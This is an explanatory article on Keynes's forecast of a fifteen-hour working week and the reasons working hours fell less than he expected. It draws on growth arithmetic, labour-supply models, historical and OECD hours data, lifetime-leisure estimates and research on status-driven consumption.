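# Keynes's fifteen-hour week forecast and why working hours did not fall that far

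## What Keynes predicted and what he assumed

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years people in the "progressive countries", by which he meant roughly Europe and North America, would be four to eight times better off. He suggested that they might work three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Incomes have grown about as he expected, but market work (work for pay, as opposed to unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare at home) has fallen much less than he suggested. In *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), Pecchi and Piga gathered responses from sixteen economists and asked how so intelligent a man could be so right about growth and so wrong about work.

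### The essay and its wording

Keynes wrote the first version of the essay before the Great Depression. According to the headnote in the *Collected Writings* edition, he tried it out in 1928 on a few small audiences, among them Winchester College's Essay Society and Cambridge's Political Economy Club. He expanded his notes for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930. Sellarès (2020), in *Keynes en Madrid y la "delightful people"*, found from Keynes's letters that he had asked the British ambassador whether a "fanciful" paper would suit the audience better than a technical one, and the ambassador said it would. The weekly *Nation and Athenaeum* printed the essay in two parts that October, and Keynes included it in *Essays in Persuasion* in 1931.

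These origins make it unclear how seriously to take the numbers. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, finds "a back-of-the-envelope flavour" in the prediction. In "Spreading the Bread Thin on the Butter", a chapter of *Revisiting Keynes*, Axel Leijonhufvud says he thinks Keynes took it more seriously than its playful tone suggests, since he presented it to five audiences and published it twice.

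Late in the essay, Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour week to spread the remaining work as widely as possible among people who might otherwise have too little of it. He did not calculate the figure from what society would need to produce. He feared that people without economic worries would not know what to do with themselves. For "many ages to come", he wrote, they would need some work to be content, because "the old Adam", his phrase for inherited human nature, would still be strong in them. Three hours a day was "quite enough to satisfy the old Adam in most of us". He gave no date for the fifteen-hour week. His hundred years applied to living standards and to the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, which he thought humanity might solve or nearly solve by then. But he opened this part of the essay by supposing that everyone would be eight times better off a century on, so 2030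 is a fair reading of the date.

The fifteen-hour week is often confused with another of Keynes's predictions, that within his own lifetime people might carry on agriculture, mining and manufacture with "a quarter of the human effort" then used. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, combined the two, as though the second prediction covered all work. They are easy to confuse because a quarter of a 48-hour week is 12 hours. But Keynes left out shops, offices, schools, hospitals and domestic service. If, for illustration, farming, mining and manufacture employed half of all workers, cutting their labour by three quarters would save 37.5 per cent of all working time. Sharing that saving equally would reduce a 48-hour week to thirty hours.

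Keynes saw technological unemployment as a danger of such rapid change. It arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he considered it a passing phase. He also made the whole forecast conditional on there being no important wars and no important increase in population. Neither condition held, but the growth he predicted still came.

### Five premises

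To get from the growth forecast to the short working week, Keynes needed several things to be true at once. He did not number them, but the argument comes apart into five:

1. Output per head in rich countries rises four to eight times in a century.
2. People can satisfy their absolute needs, and relative needs do not matter much.
3. People who have enough prefer more leisure to more income.
4. Most people share in both the higher income and the remaining work.
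5. About three hours of work a day is enough to content most people.

Keynes divided needs into absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative needs, which we feel only because meeting them puts us above others. He granted that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general level, but he based the rest of his argument on absolute needs alone. He did not estimate how large each kind was.

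Keynes also made it seem more certain than it is that people who have enough will work less. He counted absolute needs as met once people would rather put their remaining energies into "non-economic purposes", so his definition of having enough already includes a preference for leisure. By that definition, a family with plenty of food and a sound roof has not met its absolute needs if it still wants a second bathroom.

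Keynes said very little about distribution. He supposed that "we are all of us, on the average" eight times better off, which treats an average gain as a gain for everyone. As Friedman observes, he never defined the "standard of life", and a rise in average income need not reach the median household. Robert Solow, in his *Revisiting Keynes* chapter "Whose Grandchildren?", calls the neglect of distribution a serious flaw. Keynes wanted people to share out the remaining work, but he named no institution that would arrange this.

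Keynes based the figure of three hours a day only on his judgement of human nature. He seems to have worried more that people would find this too little work than too much.

### The growth arithmetic

Fourfold growth in a century requires about 1.4 per cent a year, and eightfold growth about 2.1 per cent. In support of his forecast, Keynes suggested that capital might grow by about 2 per cent a year and said that technical efficiency was already rising by more than 1 per cent. He illustrated compound interest by calculating that every pound of plunder Francis Drake brought home in 1580 had become £100,000 of British foreign investment.

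The forecast was bold for its time, but it held up. In "Back to the Future with Keynes", another chapter of *Revisiting Keynes*, Lee Ohanian estimates that British output per person in 1930 was more than 20 per cent below the level it would have reached had it followed its earlier trend after 1913. Yet Crafts finds that real output per person in Britain, which grew more slowly than most rich countries, was 5.15 times its 1931 level by 2011, having grown about 2.1 per cent a year. Friedman estimates that, as of 2015, output per head in the United States was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. Fabrizio Zilibotti's chapter in the 2008 volume gives a 17-fold rise, but he gets it by extending the growth rate of 1950 to 2000 over a century, and his sample includes poor countries as well as rich ones. For Keynes's progressive countries, the first premise looks sound, at least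 as a statement about averages.

It fits less comfortably with the fifteen-hour week. British men worked about 48 hours a week in 1931, on Crafts's figures, and Keynes was plainly thinking of men's jobs. Suppose output per hour rises eightfold, the working week falls from 48 hours to 15, and the share of people in work stays the same. Consumption then rises by

8 × 15/48 = 2.5 times,

or only 0.9 per cent a year. At the bottom of his range, with hourly output up fourfold, it rises by just a quarter in a hundred years. For people to be eight times richer in goods while working fifteen hours, output per hour must rise by

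8 × 48/15 = 25.6 times,

which takes 3.3 per cent a year for a century.

Keynes did not say whether "better off in the economic sense" included the value of extra leisure. If it did, the 2.5 figure is no contradiction, but his premise about needs becomes much more demanding, because people would have to feel they had enough at two and a half times the consumption of 1930. British consumption per person passed that level in the 1980s, according to Crafts's figures. Someone living as Keynes predicted would have had to hold their consumption there and take every later gain as time off.

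### Why higher pay need not shorten the week

A rise in the hourly wage has two opposing effects on how long people work. It makes them richer, so they can afford more leisure, which economists call the income effect. It also increases the pay they lose by taking an hour off, which tempts them to work longer. This is called the substitution effect. Keynes wrote as though only the income effect counted.

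A simple model makes the difference visible. Let T be the 112 waking hours in a week, w the hourly wage and h the hours a person chooses to work. Economists often start with Cobb-Douglas preferences, under which a person devotes a fixed fraction *a* of everything they could earn by working every waking hour to consumption, and "spends" the rest on leisure. With no income except wages, consumption is wh, and it equals awT. The wage cancels:

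h = aT.

If *a* is 0.43, the person works 48 hours whether the wage stays the same, doubles or rises eightfold, because the income and substitution effects exactly offset each other.

Now add unearned income N, such as rent or dividends. Hours become

h = aT − (1 − a)N/w.

Unearned income (N) makes people richer without raising the wages they give up for each hour of leisure, so it has only an income effect. For a person to choose a fifteen-hour week, N must be worth about 58 hours' pay. At about 84 hours' pay, the person stops working altogether.

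A third version drops the unearned income and gives the person a fixed subsistence need c0, which they must cover before dividing what is left between goods and leisure. Then

h = aT + (1 − a)c0/w.

When wages are low, people work long hours to cover the need. As wages rise, they can cover it in fewer hours, so their hours fall until they level off at *aT*. The table shows each case. The last two rows use a lower *a* so that the person still starts at 48 hours.

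**Illustration: weekly hours a person chooses as the wage rises eightfold**

| Circumstances | At the starting wage | At eight times the wage |
|---|---|---|
| Wages only | 48 | 48 |
| Fixed property income, worth 58 hours' pay at the start | 15 | 44 |
| Property income that keeps pace with wages | 15 | 15 |
| Wages only, subsistence need costing 20 hours' pay at the start | 48 | 36 |
| Wages only, subsistence need costing 41.5 hours' pay at the start | 48 | 15 |

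The bottom row is the closest to Keynes's story, but it holds only if subsistence took 86 per cent of a full-time worker's pay in 1930. Food and housing took about 42 per cent of American household spending that year, according to figures in Leijonhufvud's chapter. That is roughly the share in the row above, where the week settles at 36 hours. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a wage earner could at first respond to rising pay much as Keynes imagined and still end up working far more than fifteen hours.

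The theory was available to Keynes, or very nearly. Lionel Robbins, in *On the Elasticity of Demand for Income in Terms of Effort*, published in the same year as Keynes's essay, showed that a wage rise could either increase or reduce the amount of work people do. A higher wage lowers the effort needed to earn each pound. People work more if a 1 per cent fall in that effort leads them to seek more than 1 per cent extra income, and work less if they seek less than that. With Cobb-Douglas preferences and no unearned income, the amount of work does not change. Falgueras‐Sorauren (2010), in *New Lights on the Robbinsian Theory of Work Supply*, credits Robbins with first applying income and substitution effects to the supply of work, though *A question of incentive?* (2007) traces Robbins's main results to a 1921 article by Dennis Robertson, a Cambridge colleague of Keynes.

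Gary Becker and Luis Rayo make Robbins's point central to their chapter in *Revisiting Keynes*, "Why Keynes Underestimated Consumption and Overestimated Leisure for the Long Run". They think Keynes generalised from the wrong people. The English gentlemen he knew lived on land and financial assets, so their wealth gave them an income effect and hardly any substitution effect. Most of his grandchildren's generation would hold their wealth as skills, which earn money only while their owner is working. The table shows the same contrast. The person who works fifteen hours and draws property income worth another 58 hours' pay has only one and a half times the income of a full-time worker on the same wage, while the wage earner whose pay has risen eightfold still works 48 hours. Becker and Rayo add that "it is said" that citizens of Gulf states who live on oil revenue typically work three or four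 hours a day, but they give no data.

Becker and Rayo's diagnosis is persuasive as economics and a little less so as an account of how Keynes reached his number. He did call the wealthy "our advance guard", and he had in mind those with "an independent income but no associations or duties or ties", the group Becker and Rayo describe. But he cited them as a warning about how badly people might use their leisure, and he expected everyone else to use it quite differently. He based the three-hour day on "the old Adam", his term for the ingrained need to do some work in order to be content.

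Keynes could also reply that the substitution effect works only on people who want what the extra pay would buy. People who already have enough would not work more for a higher wage, whether or not they own property. Ohanian tested a similar idea in his chapter, using a standard growth model in which a single household represents the whole economy. He gave the household a "bliss point", a level of consumption beyond which it wants nothing more. He chose the settings to match American hours in 1889 and 1929 and let technology improve by 1.75 per cent a year. In the model, hours fell by 54 per cent between 1929 and 2029, which would turn a 48-hour week into one of about 22 hours. Extending the earlier American trend would have cut hours by 23 per cent. So Keynes's guess was not absurd for people who do approach satiation. With the preferences that growth economists normally use, which have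 no bliss point, the household's hours stay constant in the long run however rich it becomes.

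## How far working hours and lifetime work have fallen

Working hours had just fallen unusually fast when Keynes wrote his essay. Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, assembled figures for eleven European countries, the United States, Canada and Australia. Average annual hours per worker fell from 3,131 in 1870 to 2,230 in 1929, or almost 30 per cent. The fall was 35 per cent in Germany, 25 per cent in the United States and 18 per cent in Britain, where the working year was already fairly short. More than half of the average fall came after 1913, as the eight-hour day spread.

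Between 1913 and 1929 hours fell by about 1.3 per cent a year, more than four times the rate of the previous four decades. Going from a 48-hour week to a 15-hour week in a century requires a fall of about 1.2 per cent a year. Extending the 1913–1929 trend to 2030 would have given a week of about 13 hours, though Keynes did not derive his figure from this trend.

Over a longer period the trend was much slower. Friedman reports that the full-time American week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and he considers Keynes's forecast roughly consistent with that history. This seems generous, since another century of the same proportional decline would have produced a 32-hour week. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours across countries have fallen by a little less than 0.5 per cent a year, which halves them in about 150 years. At that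 rate, a 48-hour week in 1930 would fall to about 30 hours by 2030.

Working time fell partly through a shorter week and partly through more days off. In Huberman and Minns's figures, European workers had an average of 16 days of holiday and vacation in 1870 and 36 in 2000. Americans went from 4 to 20.

### Whether the fall has stopped

In the United States, the working week kept shrinking after Keynes wrote, to just under 39 hours in 1970, and then stayed roughly level. Friedman gives 39.2 hours for 2007 and 38.5 for 2012, the same as in 1980. In between, the week fell to a low of 37.9 hours during the recession, when many people could find only part-time work. Boppart and Krusell treat the lack of a trend in the post-war United States as an exception to the international pattern.

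More recent annual figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Japanese labour research institute JILPT reports them in a table, *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026). They cover full-time and part-time workers together. For comparison, working fifteen hours every week would total 780 hours a year.

**Annual hours per worker**

| Country | 1985 | 2000 | 2010 | 2019 | 2024 | Change, 2000–2024 |
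|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,880 | 1,810 | 1,823 | 1,796 | −4.5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,526 | 1,492 | 1,509 | 1,512 | −0.9% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,465 | 1,425 | 1,372 | 1,331 | −9.1% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,542 | 1,528 | 1,504 | 1,491 | −3.3% |

Of these four countries, only Britain's working hours seem to have stopped falling. British workers put in slightly more hours in 2024 than in 2010. Hours are still falling steadily in Germany and slowly in France. They are also falling slowly in the United States, after barely changing between 1985 and 2000.

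The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026* reports that hours per worker fell by an average of 0.24 per cent a year across member countries between 2023 and 2025, compared with 0.27 per cent between 1995 and 2019. It attributes the long decline in Europe largely to workers' preference for part-time jobs. The drop since late 2021 seems to come instead from full-time workers cutting back on overtime and very long weeks.

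If it kept falling by 0.27 per cent a year, the American working year would take about three centuries to reach 780 hours. Germany's would take more than 130 years at its pace since 2000. Even the Netherlands, which had the shortest average week in the European Union in 2025, averaged 31.9 hours, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *EU working hours decline in a decade of shorter weeks across sectors* (2026).

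Americans may have worked a shorter year in 1938 than they do now. Huberman and Minns estimate the 1938 figure at 1,756 hours, when employers were sharing out scarce work during the Depression. By 1950 it was back above 2,000. The comparison is rough, because their figures up to 1938 cover full-time workers and the later ones include part-timers. Some of the post-war fall in hours per worker therefore reflects the spread of part-time jobs, and full-time workers' hours fell by less.

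### The gap between Europe and the United States

Until the mid-1970s, Europeans worked more hours a year than people in the United States, Canada and Australia. By 2000 they worked far fewer, an average of 1,572 against 1,833, according to Huberman and Minns. Hours had been falling faster in Europe since 1870, so Huberman and Minns see the reversal as the end of a long process. Longer holidays in Europe account for much of the gap, including 45 per cent of the difference between Germany and the United States in 2000.

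The exact size of the gap is uncertain. For 1990, one standard source showed no difference between German and American hours, while another showed a difference of 300 hours a year. The OECD compiles its series to follow each country over time and warns against using it to compare levels between countries. But the change in direction is too large to be explained by differences in measurement. "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren 75 Years After", Zilibotti's chapter in *Revisiting Keynes*, cites figures per person aged 15 to 64, employed or not. In the mid-1970s the British, Germans and French worked 5 to 10 per cent more than Americans. By about 2000 they worked only 70 to 75 per cent as much.

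Europeans took more of their productivity growth as free time than Americans did. Between 1970 and 2000, output per hour rose by 83 per cent in France and 38 per cent in the United States, yet output per head grew faster in the United States. Zilibotti concludes that Europe was moving in the direction Keynes suggested.

### Hours per worker and hours per adult

Hours per worker can fall while a society as a whole does more paid work. The two measures are related by

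hours per adult = hours per worker × share of adults in work.

Average working hours per adult can rise even as hours per worker fall, if more adults take jobs. If 60 per cent of adults work 40 hours a week, the average is 24 hours per adult. If 66 per cent work 38 hours, it is about 25. Something like this happened in the United States, where hours per worker fell slightly between the early 1970s and 2000. Joseph Stiglitz's chapter in *Revisiting Keynes* gives average weekly hours per person of working age as 24 in 1970 and 25 in 2004. The main reason for the rise was that more women took jobs. Their participation in the labour force rose from 26 per cent in 1930 to 60 per cent in 2000.

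This matters for Keynes because he was thinking of men's jobs. American averages that Crafts cites for people aged 25 to 54, with and without jobs, show how much that leaves out:

| Weekly hours | 1930 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, market work | 44.7 | 40.1 |
| Men, home production | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Women, market work | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| Women, home production | 45.9 | 39.1 |
| One man and one woman, all work | 106.5 | 106.9 |

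A man and a woman together did as much work in 1970 as in 1930, counting both paid work and housework. Men's paid work fell by more than four and a half hours a week, but women's paid work rose by more than that, and men took on about as much housework as women gave up. Men's paid hours alone therefore overstate progress towards Keynes's forecast.

Economists disagree about how much time household appliances saved. Zilibotti cites one estimate that housework took 40 hours a week per American household in 1930, and another that it took married couples 25 hours in 2001. He also cites Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis, who found that housewives alone did more than 50 hours a week around 1930 and that housework per person did not fall over the century.

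### Surveys, diaries and the overworked American

The economist Juliet Schor made the best-known claim that Americans were working more. In *The Overworked American* (1991), she estimated that the average employed person worked 163 more hours a year in 1987 than in 1969, or roughly an extra month. The increase was 305 hours for women and 98 for men. Schor used a large government household survey in which people report their working hours. She left out those who could not find as much work as they wanted, so that rising unemployment would not hide the trend. She blamed the increase partly on a cycle of working and spending.

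Researchers who used time diaries, in which people list everything they did over a whole day, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Time for Life* (1997), John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey found that Americans had gained about five hours of free time a week between 1965 and 1985. In *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007), Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst compared diaries from 1965 to 2003 and found that leisure had risen by roughly six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women. Men gained it mainly by doing less paid work, and women by doing less unpaid work at home.

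Schor's figure and the diary averages differ partly because they count different people. Schor's figure covers people with jobs, including many women who had moved from part-year to full-year work, while the diary averages also include adults without jobs. Schor's 163 hours also cover only paid work, so they would not show a fall in housework.

Survey answers also depend on memory. People asked for their weekly hours may give their contracted hours or recall a busy week, forgetting a dentist appointment or an early finish on Friday. Robinson compared people's answers with their diaries and found that those who claimed the longest weeks overstated them most. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs objected that random error would produce the same pattern, because people who report extreme hours on one measure will tend to report less extreme hours on any other. Diaries can also mislead, since they often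 cover a single day and very busy people may not fill them in.

The diaries are better evidence of how much leisure Americans have, because they cover housework as well as paid work and rely less on memory. Schor's figures are more useful for describing what happened to women in paid jobs. Americans gained leisure, but in British diaries that Crafts reports, the free time of men aged 20 to 59 fell by 35 minutes a day between 1974 and 2014. Their paid work fell by 24 minutes a day, while their unpaid work rose by 36 minutes and their sleep by 37.

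### Counting whole lives

A weekly figure also leaves out the years before and after people work, which have increased. Zilibotti made a simple calculation of the share of waking life from age 15 that people spend at work. In his version of Keynes's forecast, 60 per cent of people work fifteen hours a week until 65, 30 per cent carry on until 70, and everyone dies at 70. Work then takes up 7.6 per cent of waking life. For 2000, he assumed that 70 per cent of people work until 65 and that everyone lives to 80. The share is then 14.4 per cent with a European week of 30 hours and 18.3 per cent with an American week of 38.

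Zilibotti gives no starting point, but putting a 48-hour week into his Keynes case, and changing nothing else, produces one of 24.5 per cent. From there, Europeans had gone about 60 per cent of the way to Keynes's forecast by 2000, and Americans a little over a third. The American share is probably slightly too high, since 38 hours a week all year comes to about a hundred hours more than Huberman and Minns report.

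Crafts did a more careful count for British men, whose annual hours of paid work fell from 2,500 in 1931 to 1,840 in 2011. Assuming they slept eight hours a night, this gave them 20 per cent more time for leisure and home production. A fifteen-hour week would have given them 52 per cent more.

Crafts also estimated how long a man of 20 could expect to spend in retirement. For each age from 50 to 89, he worked out the chance that the man would live that long, still be working and then retire, and multiplied it by the years the man would have left. The total was 4.66 years in 1931 and 16.37 in 2011. Longer lives accounted for about three-quarters of the increase and earlier retirement for the rest. These figures assume that death and retirement rates would stay at each year's level. When Crafts instead used the rates each generation has experienced or is forecast to experience, expected retirement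 grew by eight years rather than nearly twelve.

He then multiplied a man's expected working years by his annual hours to get lifetime market work, and subtracted this from his total waking hours. The remainder, which includes both leisure and home production, rose by 58.4 per cent between 1931 and 2011.

Keynes made no lifetime forecast to compare this with, so Crafts constructed one. He assumed a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65, men's housework at its 1931 level, and 1961 death rates, which were about as low as experts in the 1930s expected them to fall. These assumptions gave a rise of 53.0 per cent, so by this measure the actual outcome exceeded the forecast.

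**Expected lifetime hours of a British man aged 20**

| | Market work | Home production | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 106,100 | 12,183 | 156,969 |
| 2011 | 79,175 | 44,496 | 223,463 |
| Keynes-style projection for 2011 | 35,233 | 13,025 | 245,695 |

The result depends on treating housework as free time. Leisure alone rose by 42.4 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent in the projection. Crafts had no British diaries for 1931, so he assumed that men then did half as much housework as in the early 1970s. The rise in leisure would be 37 per cent if they did a quarter as much and 48 per cent if they did three-quarters as much, both below the projection.

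The gain in leisure and home production also owes more to longer lives than to shorter hours. A man of 20 could expect about 42 years of work in 1931 and 43 in 2011. If the man of 2011 had still worked 2,500 hours a year, he would have had about seven-tenths of the same gain by living longer. If he had worked Keynes's fifteen hours a week, the gain would have been about 85 per cent rather than 58. The men of 2011 did more than twice the lifetime market work in the projection, but they still had more leisure and home production than projected because they had many more years to live than anyone in 1930 expected.

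Those extra years were not shared equally. In 2011 a man with a degree could expect 19 years of retirement, while a man with no qualifications could expect fewer than 14. Male graduates now work slightly longer days than the least educated men, the reverse of the pattern in 1974, but they still have more leisure over a lifetime. Crafts did not make a similar calculation for women, whose paid work was rising as men's fell, so his 58 per cent figure applies only to men.

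Much of the new leisure comes late in life, when health may be failing. Crafts does not think this makes it worth less, and notes that British people aged 65 to 85 report higher life satisfaction than younger adults. He also thinks long retirements help to explain why the working week stayed long, because people have to save for them. A man who retired at 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and another 18.3 in 2011, so the later retiree needed about 1.6 times the savings to maintain the same standard of living. Final-salary pensions also discourage people from cutting their hours, because a man who goes half-time at 55 reduces his pay for ten years and then his pension for the rest of his life.

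Crafts does not estimate how many hours a week this adds, but his figures allow a rough check. A man who spent the same amount every year from the age of 20 and earned no interest on his savings would have had to pay for 47.1 years of life with 42.4 years of work in 1931, and for 59.4 years with 43.0 in 2011. Because of the longer retirement, he would have to work about 24 per cent more each year to live equally well. That would lengthen a fifteen-hour week to just under nineteen hours, and interest would probably reduce the effect. British men averaged about 35 hours a week in 2011, so saving for a longer old age can explain only a small part of the gap between actual hours and Keynes's forecast.

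## Relative consumption, status and the demand for more goods

Keynes set relative needs aside and assumed that people would one day satisfy the rest. His critics give four reasons why demand might keep growing: people want to outdo others, they judge quality by what is around them, they get used to what they have, and new goods become necessities. These reasons have different consequences, though writers often do not distinguish them. A family trying to keep up with its neighbours would lose less by working shorter hours if the neighbours did the same, but a family that has got used to a bigger house would lose just as much either way.

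### Why people go on wanting more

The American economist Thorstein Veblen described the wish to outdo others in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He thought each class copied the spending of the class above it, so the richest set the standard for everyone. He argued that people show off goods rather than free time because modern life puts them among strangers, who can see what they buy but know little else about them. *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours* (Bowles and Park, 2005) quotes his passages on this at length.

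When Juliet Schor surveyed Americans for a 1998 study, most said they felt no pressure to keep up with the Joneses. Yet people who considered themselves worse off than their friends and co-workers saved significantly less than others on similar incomes.

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, agrees with Keynes that the wish to feel superior drives little spending. But in his chapter of *Revisiting Keynes*, he objects that other people's possessions affect what we want even when we have no wish to outdo anyone. An acquaintance of his arrived at dinner in a new Lexus and said he neither knew nor cared what his neighbours drove. Frank believed him. The man liked the quiet engine and the sound of the doors closing. Frank then asked what people in 1935 would have thought of the man's previous car, which Frank supposes was a five-year-old Saab. The man said they would have been amazed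 by it, though he no longer was.

Frank argues that any sensible model of the demand for quality would include how a car's features compare with those of other cars nearby. Mathematically, such a model is almost the same as one of a person who wants to beat the neighbours. Keynes saw that relative needs might have no limit, but he defined them by the desire for superiority and so confined them to a few boastful people. Frank thinks they extend to nearly everything, including an anniversary dinner, which is memorable only if it is better than other dinners.

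The Saab example could equally illustrate habit, since its owner may have been comparing the Lexus with cars he had driven himself, not with his neighbours' cars. Becker and Rayo argue that people evolved to judge their circumstances against a reference point that rises as things improve, much as the eye registers relative rather than absolute brightness. After the initial excitement, buyers get used to a purchase and want the next one. If so, even the needs that Keynes called absolute may never be satisfied for long.

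Becker and Rayo also fault Keynes for treating technical progress as a way to make things with less labour and forgetting that it would produce new things to buy. Washing machines and televisions came soon after his essay, and computers later. They see no limit to the demand for medical treatment. Some new goods also become necessities. Friedman points out that a household can easily do without a dishwasher, but not a telephone. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, and once almost all of them did, a household without one was cut off. Cars also became necessities, because cities grew up on the assumption that people would drive. Someone living on a 1930 budget today would therefore be worse off than a person with the same budget in 1930.

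These arguments change the result of the earlier subsistence model, in which the week could fall from 48 hours to 15 because the need stayed fixed while the wage rose eightfold. If the need also rises eightfold, the week stays at 48 hours. If it rises fourfold, the week falls to about 29.

Survey answers suggest that perceived needs rose more slowly than incomes between 1950 and 1980, roughly as Keynes's argument requires, and then began to outpace them. *Varieties of the rat race* (Behringer, Gonzalez Granda and van Treeck, 2022) reports what American families said when asked for the smallest income a family of four would need "to get along" in their community. The average answer fell from 68 per cent of median income for such a family in 1950 to 53 per cent in 1980, and in recent years it has been above 70 per cent.

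### How comparison can keep hours long

Suppose two households each work 40 hours. An hour's work buys 1 unit of consumption, and an hour of leisure is worth 1.2. Each unit a household consumes above its neighbour's level adds 0.5 to its well-being, and each unit below subtracts 0.5.

If one household cuts its week to 30 hours alone, it gains 12 from leisure, loses 10 in consumption and loses another 5 by falling behind:

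12 − 10 − 5 = −3.

If both cut their hours, neither falls behind, and each gains 12 − 10 = 2.

**Illustration: change in a household's well-being, compared with both households working 40 hours**

| | Neighbour works 40 hours | Neighbour works 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Household works 40 hours | 0 | +5 |
| Household works 30 hours | −3 | +2 |

A household is better off by 3 if it stays at 40 hours, whatever its neighbour does. Both households therefore stay at 40, although both would prefer that everyone worked 30. A law or a union agreement could bring them both down to 30.

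Frank compares competition over relative consumption to an arms race, and his best example is housing. American parents bid for homes near good schools, but however much they spend, half of all children must attend schools in the bottom half. A house near a better school is a positional good, so families can work longer to pay for one without improving the average child's position.

The trap exists only if people compare leisure less than they compare goods. Suppose each hour of leisure above the neighbour's also added 0.5. A household that cut its hours alone would then gain 5 from having more free time than the neighbour, cancelling the 5 it lost from having fewer goods. It would be 2 better off even if no one else cut their hours. In this example, cutting hours alone is worthwhile if each hour of relative leisure adds more than 0.3.

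In his chapter , Stiglitz works out what happens when people care only about their hours and about how their consumption compares with other people's. Let w be the hourly wage, h hours of work and C what others consume. An extra hour of work raises a person's relative consumption by w/C. If everyone earns the same wage and works the same hours, C equals wh, so

w/C = w/(wh) = 1/h.

If people judge their consumption only by comparison with other people's, they work the same hours when everyone's wages rise, and the extra consumption makes none of them feel better off. This is an extreme case, but it shows that comparison alone would keep the working week constant rather than lengthen it.

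Stiglitz gives another reason, unrelated to rivalry, for households to cut their hours together. A holiday is worth more to a husband if his wife can take it too. If each takes one day off without coordinating in a month with 21 working days, they have a 1 in 21 chance of getting the same day. Many European countries solve this by having most people go on holiday at the same time.

### Do people compare leisure less than goods?

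Solnick and Hemenway (1998) tested this in *Is more always better?* by asking respondents at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds, one where they had more of something than other people and one where they had a larger amount but other people had more still. For income, about half chose to have more than others, even though it meant half the purchasing power. Respondents cared least about relative position when asked about holidays.

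A larger German survey found a narrower gap between income and leisure. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) questioned 1,552 people online in December 2022. Respondents chose between receiving €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, and receiving €4,000 while others received €6,000. For income, 32.8 per cent chose the lower amount that put them ahead of others, and 25.3 per cent made the equivalent choice for leisure.

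The true gap may be wider than those 7.5 percentage points. People who believed that hard work pays were more likely to choose the option that gave them more leisure than others, perhaps because it also meant longer working hours. People who were short of money may have chosen the higher income whatever others received. Still, two-thirds of respondents did not choose relative income, and the choices were hypothetical.

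Leisure may also affect status. In Veblen's day, idleness was a mark of wealth. *Veblen in Reverse* (2009), which draws on time diaries from several countries, raises the possibility that the link between status and leisure has since reversed. If being busy now impresses people, a household that cuts its hours when others do not loses status both for having less to spend and for having more free time. Comparing hours, and not only goods, would then keep people at work.

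### Inequality and working hours

Bowles and Park turned Veblen's idea into a prediction about inequality. In their model, people compare their consumption with that of a richer group. Let C be the richer group's consumption, v the strength of the comparison and d the burden of an hour's work. A person chooses hours to maximise

ln(wh − vC) − dh,

which gives

h = 1/d + vC/w.

The consumption of the rich plays the same role as a subsistence need. If it grows at the same rate as wages, working hours do not change. Hours rise if it grows faster than wages and fall if it grows more slowly.

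To test this, Bowles and Park compared average annual hours in ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998 with the ratio of 90th-percentile earnings to median earnings. They adjusted for wages, income per head, unemployment, union membership, women's share of employment and lasting differences between countries. A one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio went with 3.4 per cent longer hours. Taken literally, their estimates imply that inequality accounted for 59 per cent of the gap in hours between the United States and Sweden in 1992. The 59 per cent figure should be treated with caution because it uses OECD data to compare levels of hours between countries.

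Longer hours might cause inequality rather than result from it, and Bowles and Park could not find a source of variation in inequality that would settle the question. The previous year's inequality predicted hours about as well as the current year's, which is some evidence that inequality affects hours. Unequal pay may also lengthen hours by giving people more to gain from promotion. But that would not easily explain Park's finding that American wives of full-time workers were more likely to be in the labour force where men's incomes were more unequal, since a wife's job is unlikely to help her husband get promoted.

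Later studies have found the same pattern with other data. *Veblen effects, political representation, and the reduction in working time* (Oh, Park and Bowles, 2012) covered ten countries over the twentieth century and found that hours were longer when the gap between the richest and everyone else was wider, and shorter when workers had more political representation. Behringer, Gonzalez Granda and van Treeck found that in 17 European countries and the United States between 1983 and 2019, a 10-point rise in the top 1 per cent's share of income was associated with 1.7 per cent longer hours.

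For an American worker, 1.7 per cent is about 30 hours a year. A fifteen-hour week would mean roughly 1,000 fewer hours a year than Americans work now, so growing inequality can account for only a small part of the shortfall. Comparison as a whole could still have a much larger effect. The regressions estimate what happens when inequality changes, but in Bowles and Park's formula comparison adds vC/w to everyone's hours even when inequality stays the same, and nobody has observed a society in which v is zero to compare with.

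Behringer and his co-authors also found shorter hours where governments provided more services in kind, such as education and childcare, but not where they paid out more in cash. This fits Frank's account of parents competing for schools, since a family has less reason to earn more if it cannot buy a place at a better school. However, the comparison does not adjust for other lasting differences between countries, and those with generous public services differ from the United States in many ways.

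### Working and spending

The explanations so far assume that households choose their own hours. Schor, whose estimate of rising American hours drew much criticism, observes that most employees cannot. In her account, employers fix the working week and pass on productivity gains as money rather than time. Households spend the extra pay and come to depend on the new standard of living. If they are later offered shorter hours for less pay, they prefer to keep the income.

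A simpler explanation is that workers prefer more income to shorter hours and employers give them what they want. In surveys that Bowles and Park cite, most workers were content with their current hours and pay, and most in the European Community would have chosen a pay rise over a shorter week. But these answers also fit Schor's account, because people who have adapted to higher spending will want to maintain it. The surveys cannot show how workers came to hold their current preferences.

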